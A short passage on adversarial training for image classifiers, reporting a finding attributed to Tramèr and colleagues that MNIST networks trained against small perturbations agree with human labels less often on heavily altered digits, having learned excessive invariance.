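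Adversarial training can still have side effects when the limit is small. Tramèr and colleagues found that on MNIST digits altered by 0.3 or more, even networks trained with limits below 0.1 matched people's labels less often than an undefended network did. So the trained networks had learned to ignore meaningful changes much larger than any they were trained to resist.
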